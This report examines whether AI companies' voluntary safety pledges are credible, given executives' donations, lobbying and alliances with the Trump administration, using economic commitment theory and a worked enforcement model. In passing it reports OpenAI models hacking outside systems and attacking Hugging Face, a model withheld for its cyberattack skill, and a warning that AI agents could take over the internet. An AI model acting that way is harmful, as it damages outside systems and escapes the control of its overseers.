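# Tech executives' alliances with political leaders and whether their AI commitments can be trusted

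## What have AI executives promised, and how does politics come in?

On September 29, 2026, leaders of six American technology companies signed a one-page safety pledge at the White House, and President Donald Trump also signed it. The "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" is voluntary, meaning that no law required it and no law directly enforces it. The signers promised to put internal controls on their AI models, bring in outside auditors and have board committees read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Trump continues to oppose federal legislation on AI, and Congress is at an impasse. After lunch, Trump took reporters' questions on the White House driveway for about half an hour while the executives stood behind him.

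The companies that build frontier models (AI models that are among the most capable of their time) have made public promises about safety for years. Many of their leaders also trade money, investment, contracts and support with governments. Do those dealings make the promises less trustworthy, more trustworthy, or neither?

### The companies and their leaders

Seven companies matter most here.

- OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Sam Altman is its chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, signed the accord.
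- Anthropic makes the Claude models. Its chief executive is Dario Amodei, whom Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes as the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down.
- Google builds the Gemini models, largely at its laboratory Google DeepMind. Sundar Pichai runs the company.
- Meta owns Facebook and Instagram and trains models of its own under its founder, Mark Zuckerberg.
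- xAI makes the chatbot Grok. Elon Musk founded it, and it is now part of SpaceX, his rocket company.
- Nvidia designs many of the chips on which the others train their models, so its chief executive, Jensen Huang, gains when almost any of them expands.
- Microsoft was OpenAI's main early corporate backer and also develops its own models. It did not sign the accord. Two weeks earlier it had published its own code of conduct on keeping humans in control of AI.

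Some of these people are closer to Trump than others. At the lunch, Huang sat on Trump's right and Musk on his left, according to a seating chart Trump posted (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Huang also advises Trump on AI, as does David Sacks, the former White House "AI czar" (AFP, 2026, *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet*).

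Anthropic is the company least friendly with Trump. Basu calls Amodei a "MAGA bogeyman", after the slogan of Trump's movement, and earlier that month Trump had boasted of stopping Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. Amodei still signed the accord and called it "a start", and Zuckerberg said much the same. A signature therefore does not distinguish the president's friends from his critics.

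### Five kinds of promise

"AI safety commitment" covers several quite different things, and the differences decide how anyone could check them.

The most familiar promises concern testing and disclosure. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the Biden administration that they would have people inside and outside the company test their models before release, and would report publicly on what the models can and cannot do. ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) lists "Ensuring products are safe before introducing them to the public" first among the pledges. It is easy to check whether a company published a report, and outside researchers have since scored the companies on this, but it is much harder to establish whether the testing was any good.

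A conditional pause is a promise to stop if something happens. On the day of the signing, Altman told the television channel CNBC, "We are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model." OpenAI had in fact halted the rollout of a new model the day before over safety concerns. But Altman named no condition, so nobody outside OpenAI could use his statement to work out when the company would have to stop. The signatories of the Seoul commitments of May 2024 went further. They promised to publish safety frameworks (policies stating which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them), and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below a threshold. That promise states a condition, but it leaves a large gap because the companies set the thresholds themselves.

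Some companies also promise to prohibit customers from using their models for certain purposes. Anthropic sought assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). Such limits are unusual among commitments because the customer, which is sometimes the state, has a direct interest in removing them.

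Executives have also made promises about what their companies are for. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose founders said they would develop AI for the benefit of humanity, free of any need to earn a return. Eleven years later, Basu reports, it was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, while Altman said it would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Its leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and also warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Readers may see hypocrisy or candor in these facts, but they at least show how much money the companies must now weigh against their stated purposes.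 Those purposes are also vague enough that a company can reconcile almost any decision with them.

The last kind is support for regulation. *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (Boak, 2026) reports that Amodei, Altman and Musk all called for more government oversight of AI in September 2026. Amodei made his call in an essay, fearing that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. Two months earlier, a group of OpenAI's models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Altman agreed with Amodei and wrote that no amount of competitive pressure should justify recklessness. Trump replied that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

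An executive who promises to support regulation is promising to lobby for it, so the promise can be checked against the company's lobbying, including on laws that would bind the company. In March 2025, for instance, OpenAI asked the Trump administration to override pending state AI laws with federal ones. A company might ask for this because it wants good federal rules, or because it wants no rules and expects Congress to do nothing.

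### US policy from 2023 to 2026

| Date | What happened | Duty on AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 and 2024 | Sixteen companies make eight commitments on safety, security and trust to the Biden administration (the 2023 White House commitments) | None: voluntary |
| October 2023 | President Joe Biden signs an executive order on AI safety | Developers of the most powerful models must share safety-test results with the government |
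| January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order | The reporting duty ends |
| July 2025 | Trump's administration publishes its AI Action Plan, which favors faster development and fewer rules | None |
| December 2025 | Trump signs an order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws and to tie some federal money to states' compliance | None: the targets are duties under state law |
| June 2026 | Trump signs an order on testing | None: developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before wider release |
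| September 2026 | Six companies sign the White House accord | None: voluntary |

A general federal safety duty on frontier developers existed for less than 15 months. It rested on an executive order, which the next president could cancel alone, and Trump did so on his first day in office. Boak points out that Trump then took more than 16 months to issue a fuller order of his own. The 2023 commitments were similarly weak because the companies made them to an administration that lost office, and its successor had no particular reason to hold anyone to them.

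Since then, the administration has combined deregulation with some oversight. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test powerful models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) presents this as a sharp change from the earlier approach of rapid innovation without guardrails. Trump has resisted a federal law on the safety of frontier models, though in 2025 he signed one against sexual deepfakes.

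The December 2025 order attempts to preempt state AI laws, meaning to override or block them through federal action. House Republicans had put a ten-year ban on such laws into a spending bill in May 2025, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so Trump's agencies have to rely on lawsuits and funding conditions. Six months after the order, states were regulating AI more and more, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). California already had a law requiring frontier developers to publish safety information, and New York's equivalent takes effect in January 2027.

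### How a government changes the price of a promise

A company that cares only about its own interest will keep a promise when it loses less by keeping it than by breaking it. It weighs the delay, lost sales and lost contracts that might come from keeping the promise against the fines, lawsuits, lost customers and staff resignations that might come from breaking it. Real executives also have values, and some will keep a promise at a loss, but this comparison is enough to show where politics enters.

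A friendly government can reduce the consequences of breaking a promise. Suppose a company has promised outside testing before every release, then learns that a rival will launch next week. If a statute requires the test, the company faces a penalty for skipping it. If the president opposes such a statute and his lawyers are challenging the states that have passed one, the company mostly risks embarrassment, even if its executives never asked the government to intervene.

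A hostile government can raise K. Anthropic's limits on military use did it little harm until the Pentagon objected to them. The company then faced an attempt to label its models a security risk. Boak also mentions a temporary ban on one of its more advanced models, but this is a weaker example because Boak does not tie the ban to any promise that Anthropic had refused to drop. This pressure works against a company that is trying to keep its word, and it shows rivals that they may lose a large customer if they make a similar promise.

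Closeness to government can also make companies' promises easier to keep and harder to break. When Altman endorsed a slower pace, he said companies would need Washington's help with "international coordination". This makes sense, because a company loses far less by pausing if its competitors pause too. In December 2026 the White House published dates by which the six signers are to hire auditors and set minimum internal standards (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The pledges remain voluntary, but a company that misses a published date can be asked to explain why. Whether the government helps depends on which promises it wants kept, and for the Trump administration that has varied by promise and by company.

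### Sincerity, conduct and evidence

Arguments about whether to trust AI executives often treat as one three questions that can have different answers: whether the executive is sincere, whether the company will do what it promised, and whether outsiders can tell.

Much of the public argument is about whether AI executives are sincere. Vice President JD Vance said that AI companies "begging the government to regulate them" felt to him like "a bit of a Trojan horse". Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, distrusts the accord for nearly the opposite reason: he wants more than self-policing. But he is also concerned with motives, and told Rugaber and colleagues that the labs' intentions must be "well-aligned with the broader interest of the American public". An executive's political dealings are poor evidence of sincerity, because both an executive who is cynical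 about safety and one who is frightened of AI and wants the government to act have good reason to have lunch with the president.

A sincere executive may still run a company that breaks its promises. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. According to Duball, the emails behind that story showed executives calling for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. This does not prove that Altman's statements about safety are lies. Deadlines and competition can produce the same result even when a company's leader is sincere, and leaders can be replaced. Conversely, cynical executives sometimes comply because a court would punish them otherwise. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society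 at Harvard, responded to the accord by arguing that the risks would be reduced only by legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers, none of which depends on what the executives at the signing privately believe.

Outsiders may also struggle to tell whether a company has kept its promises. The public learned of the OpenAI warnings months later, because a newspaper saw company emails. Trump defended self-policing by telling reporters that the models are so complex that it is very hard for anyone to come in and examine them, but that is at least as good an argument for independent inspectors with real access. The government has its own testers at a Commerce Department center now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. (On the day of the accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial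 intelligence".) As of November 2026, staff there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). This does not show that anyone has changed a test result. But if the testers answer to an administration that has staked its economic record on AI, a clean result from them is weaker evidence that a company kept its promise.

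## What makes a promise about the future believable?

Executives can make the same safety promise whether or not they intend to keep it, so outsiders need more than its wording to judge it. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem since the 1950s, mostly in cases involving job applicants, kings and nuclear powers. They call a promise credible if the promiser will have reason to keep it when the time comes. By this definition, even a liar can make a credible promise if breaking it would bring a large fine, and an honest person may be unable to make one if their circumstances are about to change.

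### When talk alone is informative

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making or breaking, but it can still carry information. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something and a receiver who has to act on what the sender reports. If the two want the same outcome, the sender can tell the whole truth and the receiver can believe it. If they want opposite outcomes, the receiver learns nothing useful, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. Between those extremes, the sender's messages are honest but vague.

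Suppose a company knows how dangerous its new model is on a scale from 0 to 100. The regulator considers every score equally likely and wants restrictions that match the true score, while the company wants them 10 points lower. If the regulator took exact scores at face value, the company would understate its score by 10 points, so the regulator cannot believe exact scores. But the company can credibly report "lower" for any score under 70 and "higher" for any score above it. The regulator responds with restrictions of 35 or 85, the middle of each range. A company with a score of 70 would prefer restrictions of 60, which is equally far from both, so no company on either side of the cutoff gains by misreporting. If the disagreement grows from 10 points to 25, the cutoff rises to 100, and the regulator learns nothing from the report because every model gets the same label.

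Like the public, AI developers have an interest in avoiding a catastrophe, so their warnings of one carry some weight, unless the warnings also help them sell products or hamper rivals. They have much less interest than the public in waiting for another month of tests, so a company's word alone is weak evidence that its model is safe enough to release.

### Costs that separate the sincere from the rest

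An action can be better evidence than talk if it would be too expensive for someone who lacks the quality it is meant to show. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes an employer who cannot see how productive applicants are. Some are worth 1 to the employer and others 2. Reaching education level *y* costs the less productive applicants *y* but the more productive ones only *y*/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches level 1.5 and 1 to everyone else. Less productive applicants would have to spend 1.5 to gain 1, so they don't get the education, while more productive applicants spend only 0.75 for the same gain, so they do. The employer can then tell the two groups apart, even though in this example education makes nobody better at the job. If education cost both groups the same, they would all make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

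The expense of a safety measure proves little by itself, because a company worth a trillion dollars can pay for a safety institute whether or not it plans to follow the institute's advice. An outside audit with full access is more informative, because a careless company has more to fix and more to fear from the auditor's report. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) proposes a similar check for AI companies' displays of good intent, which is to ask how hard they would be to fake.

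Real cases are rarely as clear-cut as Spence's. In April 2026 Anthropic published a report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public because of its skill at cyberattacks. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic gave access to selected technology partners instead, so that defenders could get ahead of attackers. Giving up general sales of its most capable model was costly, and a company indifferent to the danger would have had less reason to do it. But the decision also advertised how powerful the model was and spared Anthropic the blame for attacks the public might have carried out with it, so a purely commercial company might have made the same choice.

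### Good plans that nobody wants to carry out

Even if we correctly read what someone intends now, we may not know what they will do later. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a government that wants no houses in a flood plain. Its best plan is to announce that it will never build levees there, so that nobody moves in. Once people have built houses, though, protecting them is worth the money. Everyone can foresee this, so they build, and the government pays for the levees.

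Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if each choice is the best one given what has already happened and that later choices will be made the same way. The plan that looks best at the outset often fails this condition, a problem economists call time inconsistency. It can arise even when everyone is sensible and farsighted, because the official who decides about the levees has no reason to consider how people's expectations of that decision affected where they built. Patents raise the same difficulty. Once an invention exists, the public would do best to let everyone copy it, but if inventors expected that, fewer would invent. Governments deal with this by fixing the length of a patent in law beforehand.

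A company's promise to pause if a model becomes dangerous resembles the promise about levees. The company's promise reassures staff, customers and legislators immediately. By the time a model reaches the danger point, the company has already enjoyed that benefit and spent the training money, and a rival may be weeks behind. The company now has much more to lose by stopping than it did by promising to stop. Governments face the same temptation to back out. A government may sensibly threaten to punish any developer that skips its safety tests, but find it much less appealing to punish the country's leading AI company in the middle of a race with China.

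### Letting someone else enforce the promise

One way to make a promise believable is to give up the freedom to change course. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) gives the example of a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. Saying "I won't go higher" achieves little, so the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. Any higher price would now cost the buyer more than the house is worth, and a seller who understands this has to take the offer or lose the sale.

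The same logic applies to companies. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) observes that corporations have a legal "right" to be sued. He calls this "the power to make a promise", since few people would lend to a company they could never take to court.

Schelling also explains how such arrangements fail. In 1950 the agency that ran the Marshall Plan, America's aid program for postwar Europe, said it would give more money to countries with sound policies and less to the others. This was not believable because the agency had not fixed the base amounts, so nobody could have told afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything. Safety thresholds that a company can define later have the same defect. The seller of the house can also pay the third party to call off the bet. If the third party behind a safety promise is a government on good terms with the company, the company may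 be able to get the government to release it from the promise.

The best-known historical case is borrowing by English kings. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argue that a ruler can make promises believable either by building a record of responsible behavior or by accepting rules that leave no room to break them. They add that building a record has very rarely worked, because rulers short of money eventually cheat. In 1617 James I borrowed roughly £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent. He paid the interest but refused to return the principal, which the Crown did not repay until 1628.

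Reputation restrains a ruler who expects to need more loans, but not one who is fighting for survival or has found another lender. Edward I, for example, confiscated the wealth of England's Jews in the late thirteenth century, after Italian merchants had begun operating on a larger scale. AI companies in a close race may be similarly tempted to put immediate needs ahead of their reputations.

After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the king needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan. Parliament could audit his spending, and he could no longer dismiss judges at will. Parliament represented the wealthy people who lent the money, so those likely to lose from a default could now veto it. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14 percent in the early 1690s to 6–8 percent by the end of the decade,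 and to 3 percent in the 1730s.

Other historians dispute part of this. Sussman and Yafeh, in *Constitutions and Commitment* (a later paper with the same main title), found that the extra interest lenders demanded for the risk of British debt stayed high and even rose in the decades after 1688. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible commitment in early modern Europe*, accepts that more veto points can help but argues that their effect depends on the partisan interests of those who hold them. Stasavage's objection matters most for AI, because a regulator with every legal power to punish a broken promise adds little credibility if it answers to people who would rather it not use that power.

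### Four ways to put a cost behind a promise

*Decoding Intentions* (October 2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, applies this theory to AI. The paper, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes four kinds of cost, a scheme taken from Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021). *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) sorts the four by when the sender incurs the cost and whether it depends on what the sender does next. The examples below are CSET's.

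| Cost | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the bill? | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes: the sender pays only for breaking the promise | Publicly committing to test models |
| Sunk cost | Now | No | Building large testing facilities |
| Installment cost | Later | No | Tracking how data centers use AI chips |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes: the sender can recover some of it | Investing in models whose workings people can interpret |

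Reducible costs are the least obvious. In Quek's example, a government builds bomb shelters. It pays for them immediately, but it will lose fewer people if it goes to war, so its threat to fight becomes more believable. Similarly, a company that pays for interpretable models recovers some of the money if it inspects them before each release, because the inspections are easier, but saves nothing if it never inspects them.

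CSET defines a costly signal as one whose sender will lose something by backing down. Strictly, that excludes sunk and installment costs, which the sender bears either way and which are the easiest to misread. Patell and Guest, writing about states that might gain overwhelming power through AI, argue that an aggressive state would accept sunk costs too, because it gains even more than a peaceful one by looking harmless until it is strong. Likewise, a company that planned to drop its safeguards once it led the field would willingly fund a testing laboratory in the meantime. Patell and Guest also warn that a penalty that looks large today may be small compared with later gains, and that the people who made a promise can leave or change their minds. Both warnings apply to companies, although a company, unlike a state with overwhelming power, is still subject to the courts.

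### A worked example

A simple model puts numbers on the choice that a self-interested company faces between keeping a promise and breaking it. The company keeps its promise if

d(eF + R) ≥ G + K

The left side is what the company expects to lose by breaking the promise, where d is the chance that someone detects the breach, e is the chance that the authorities then act, F is the penalty they impose, and R is the damage to the company's reputation. The right side is what the company loses by keeping the promise, where G is the gain it gives up and K is whatever a government takes from a company that keeps its word. K can include lost government contracts. In June 2026, a national security directive told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends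 mixed signals* (2026).

The numbers below are illustrative. Each case starts from d = 0.6, e = 1, F = 3, R = 1, G = 2 and K = 0, and changes only what the first column lists.

| Case | Expected loss from breaking | Cost of keeping | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2.4 | 2 | Keeps |
| An allied government halves e to 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | Breaks |
| A hostile government raises K to 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.5 | Breaks |
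| No law, so F = 0 | 0.6 | 2 | Breaks |
| An allied government halves e, but gets rivals to pause too, so G = 1 | 1.5 | 1 | Keeps |

In the starting case, the company breaks its promise if e falls slightly, to below about 0.78, or K rises slightly, to above 0.4. A purely voluntary promise relies on reputation alone, so the company would keep it only if R were more than 3.3, over three times the assumed figure. In the last row, coordination lowers the cost of keeping the promise enough that the company keeps it despite weak enforcement.

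The model leaves out a good deal, including any moral reasons executives may have to keep their word. Economists often assume that lying itself carries no penalty, which Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats as one extreme of a continuum. If guilt adds another 0.5 to the leaders' penalty for breaking the company's promise, whether or not anyone finds out, the company in the second row just keeps it.

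Penalties are also uncertain and arrive late, while the gain from breaking a promise often comes immediately. A company in a hurry might value future losses at only 80 percent of their size, which would reduce the loss of 2.4 at the starting point to 1.92 and lead the company to break the promise. Finally, outsiders may excuse a single breach, especially if the company has a good explanation. Schelling noted that anyone who backs down needs an excuse, preferably a reinterpretation of the original commitment, and vague commitments are easy to reinterpret. For these reasons, the model cannot predict what a particular company will do. It is more useful for working out whether a political change makes companies more or less likely to keep their promises.

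### Four tests for a promise

The theory suggests four questions to ask of any AI company's promise, including those of companies with a reputation for caution.

- Is it specific? A promise needs to state who will do what, by when or under what condition. Otherwise the company can redefine it when it becomes inconvenient, and nobody can show that it broke its word.
- Can outsiders check it? This is d in the model. Nobody can check a promise to take safety seriously, and whether anyone can check a promise about internal testing depends on who gets to look.
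- Who can enforce it? The enforcer needs both the power to impose a cost and a reason to use it, and must not be someone whom the company can persuade to let it off. Courts, regulators, customers and staff differ widely on all of this.
- What has keeping it cost? A company that has given up revenue, time or a contract to keep a promise has provided evidence that a signature cannot, provided that a less committed company would have balked at the price. If keeping the promise has cost nothing so far, the company may still be sincere, but nobody has yet seen what it does when the promise gets in its way.

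## What have AI executives and political leaders given each other?

In a political bargain, executives give political leaders something of value and receive policy, contracts, access or protection in return. The bargain can be explicit or tacit, but it is likely to be tacit because explicitly trading a gift for an official decision would be bribery. Outsiders mostly have to judge whether a bargain exists from what each side gave, when, and what might have happened anyway.

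### Gifts and pledges from executives

| Date | Giver | Gift or payment | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Elon Musk | Spending to elect Trump and other Republicans | Roughly $290 million |
| Around January 2025 | Amazon, Google, Meta and Nvidia; Altman personally | Trump's inauguration | $1 million each |
| January to September 2025 | Meta, X and YouTube | Settling Trump's lawsuits against them | $25 million, about $10 million and $24.5 million |
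| September 2025 | Greg Brockman | MAGA Inc., Trump's super PAC | $25 million |
| By October 2025 | Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others | White House ballroom | Mostly undisclosed |
| 2026 | Musk | Republican midterm campaigns | An estimated $474 million |

Musk gave by far the most. In 2024 most of his money went through America PAC, a super PAC he founded to help elect Trump. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. The 2024 figure comes from federal filings. The 2026 figure is an estimate from an opinion article, The Fulcrum's *Elon Musk spent $474M trying to save Congress for Republicans* (2026).

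The inauguration gifts were far smaller, but they came from more of the industry. The inaugural committee raised about $239 million. A million dollars is trivial to a company the size of Google, so by Spence's logic the gift is almost no evidence of the giver's commitment to Trump. Some companies may have given mainly to avoid being the only one that hadn't.

The settlements ended lawsuits that Trump had brought after the platforms suspended his accounts in January 2021. A federal judge had already dismissed the case against Twitter (now X), so the companies probably paid to improve relations with Trump as well as to limit their legal risk. YouTube's settlement included $22 million for the ballroom that Trump is building at the White House.

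The White House published a list of donors to its ballroom but not how much most of them gave. *The AI Election* (2026), a report by Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against the large technology companies, asserts that the industry supplied most of the $300 million and that the administration later dropped federal investigations into the industry. Outsiders can't check the first claim without the amounts. The timing in the second claim isn't enough to establish that the gifts caused the decisions.

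Brockman's gift is better documented. It made up nearly a quarter of what MAGA Inc. raised between July 1 and December 22, 2025, according to News Channel Nebraska's *Trump's super PAC builds a nearly $300 million cash stockpile*. The Brennan Center, a policy institute, notes that Brockman's wife Anna shared in the giving, and calculates that 96 percent of MAGA Inc.'s funds came from donors who gave $1 million or more. Trump cannot run for president again, so this money mainly gives him power over other Republicans' campaigns.

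Executives also promised Trump that they would invest in the United States. At a White House dinner on September 4, 2025, he asked technology leaders how much they would spend in the country. Zuckerberg answered at least $600 billion through 2028. Apple's Tim Cook also said $600 billion, Pichai said $250 billion over two years, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella said up to $80 billion a year. A microphone then picked up Zuckerberg telling Trump, "I wasn't sure what number you wanted to go with." Zuckerberg later explained that he had briefed Trump on figures for two periods and hadn't known which one Trump meant.

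Even if that explanation is right, the pledges committed the companies to little. The companies already planned to spend heavily on data centers, nobody had defined what counted as investment, and they faced no penalty for falling short. The pledges were still useful to Trump, who could present private building plans as an achievement of his presidency.

### What the government gave or allowed

Trump appointed people from the tech industry to advise him on AI. In December 2024 he named David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had hosted a fundraiser for him that June, as his AI and crypto czar. He also chose Sriram Krishnan, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, as a senior policy adviser on AI. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that Sacks had kept stakes in hundreds of technology companies while in office. Sacks denied any conflict of interest. Both men were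 already skeptical of heavy regulation, so companies that shared this view had advocates in the White House before they made any requests.

On January 21, 2025, Trump launched Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on AI data centers over four years, at the White House with Altman, Oracle's Larry Ellison and SoftBank's Masayoshi Son. The money was to come from private investors, but Trump publicly backed the project and promised emergency declarations to help it get electricity. Musk, who was then working for Trump and had long been feuding with Altman, wrote that the backers didn't have the money.

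The Trump administration has let Nvidia sell chips to China in return for a share of the revenue. In early April 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, where seats cost $1 million. NPR reported that the White House then dropped a plan to restrict sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Within days the government imposed the restriction anyway, and Nvidia expected to lose about $5.5 billion. In July, after Huang met Trump again, the government reversed the decision, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15 percent of the revenue from those sales. In December Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China a stronger chip, the H200, in return for 25 percent of the revenue. Huang had argued that selling to China would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. That may have persuaded Trump, but the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick,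 tied the July reversal to trade talks over rare earth metals.

The Gulf deals also mixed diplomacy with salesmanship. In May 2025 the administration scrapped Biden's planned limits on chip exports, and Trump toured the Gulf. Altman, Huang and Musk joined him in Saudi Arabia. Nvidia agreed to sell 18,000 advanced chips to Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, and OpenAI and its partners announced a large data center in Abu Dhabi. Anthropic also decided to seek money from the region. In a memo that WIRED published in July 2025, Amodei told staff that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in Anthropic that September.

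In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, so government contracts did not go only to Trump's allies.

The campaign against state AI laws helped some companies more directly than others. The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop a bill on AI transparency. Yet Semafor reported in May 2026 that the White House had given OpenAI its approval to pursue regulation in the states. The administration was apparently willing to accept some state rules when a company it trusted asked for them.

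### The super PACs and the 2026 midterms

AI money also went to two rival super PAC networks. Fortune (2025) reported that Leading the Future launched that August with $100 million and an outlook close to Sacks's. Public First followed a few months later to oppose it.

Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) describes the super PACs' aims and spending. The fundraising totals below are the groups' own figures, as reported in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

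| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| AI donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; the Brockmans | Anthropic, $40 million with conditions; Amodei, $1 million |
| Raised | Over $140 million by April 2026 | Over $80 million by June 2026 |
| Spent on Alex Bores's primary | Over $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

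Anthropic gave its $40 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit at the center of the network, in two equal payments in February and July 2026. It barred the nonprofit from spending the money to influence any candidate's election (Anthropic, 2026). This condition is weaker than it seems, because money for public education can free other donors' money for campaigns. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to the super PAC network.

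Anthropic's gifts deserve the same suspicion as Brockman's because the company was paying for influence over laws that would affect its own profits. In its favor, the policies it publicly supports would apply to Anthropic itself and include independent evaluation and civil penalties. But it also wants tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on rivals that train models on its outputs, both of which could help it commercially. Anthropic could sincerely want safety rules and still prefer the ones that hurt its competitors more.

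The networks' largest fight was over Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's law on frontier AI and was seeking a Democratic nomination for Congress. Sledge calculated from federal records that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on this race. Stan's later figures put the race at about $23 million. Bores lost in June, although Public First, which supported him, had outspent Leading the Future, which opposed him. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not gain an ally from Bores's defeat.

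After that, the networks mostly avoided close contests. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to competitive general election races. Leading the Future's affiliates spent the most on such a race, $4.8 million to support Republican Darline Graham for Senate in South Carolina, but Graham lost. In all, AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that Democrats won control of Congress. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

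Such groups' win rates are a poor measure of their power. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which Leading the Future modeled itself, advertised victories in 86 of 93 races. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake had won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Backing safe candidates can still earn a donor gratitude and access, but it doesn't show that the donor decides elections. Legislators who doubt that a super PAC can unseat them also have less reason to abandon a safety bill.

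### The testing order of May 2026

The best-documented case of lobbying against an AI safety policy during Trump's second term concerns an executive order on AI testing, which he postponed. He had invited technology executives to the White House on May 21, 2026, to watch him sign it, but he called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand, when some of them were already traveling to Washington.

The order was a response to the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The draft invited developers to let national security agencies test their most powerful models for up to 90 days. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) quotes the draft as placing this period before a model's release to "other trusted partners", which was not necessarily before its public launch. Taking part was voluntary, and the draft explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing.

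The industry was divided. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support. Other companies wanted to cut the 90 days to 14. Officials were also arguing, because the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies both wanted to run the testing. The draft gave the Treasury a leading role, which puzzled some in the industry. Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other supporters of the president signed a letter asking him to require the government to test and approve powerful models before release.

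Sacks had left his post in late March but still attended briefings on the draft, and he told officials he could accept it. Late on Wednesday, May 20, he began to object that a voluntary review might become mandatory. He called Trump the next morning without warning White House staff, according to a Politico report cited in The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*.

Musk's and Zuckerberg's roles are much less certain. The Washington Post reported that their calls helped persuade Trump not to sign. Musk replied that this was false, that he still didn't know what was in the order, and that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. Meta likewise told reporters that Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only afterward. Both denials appear in *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026). Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) places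 all three men's conversations with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. That timing fits either version, since Trump could have decided early on Thursday and taken the calls later that morning.

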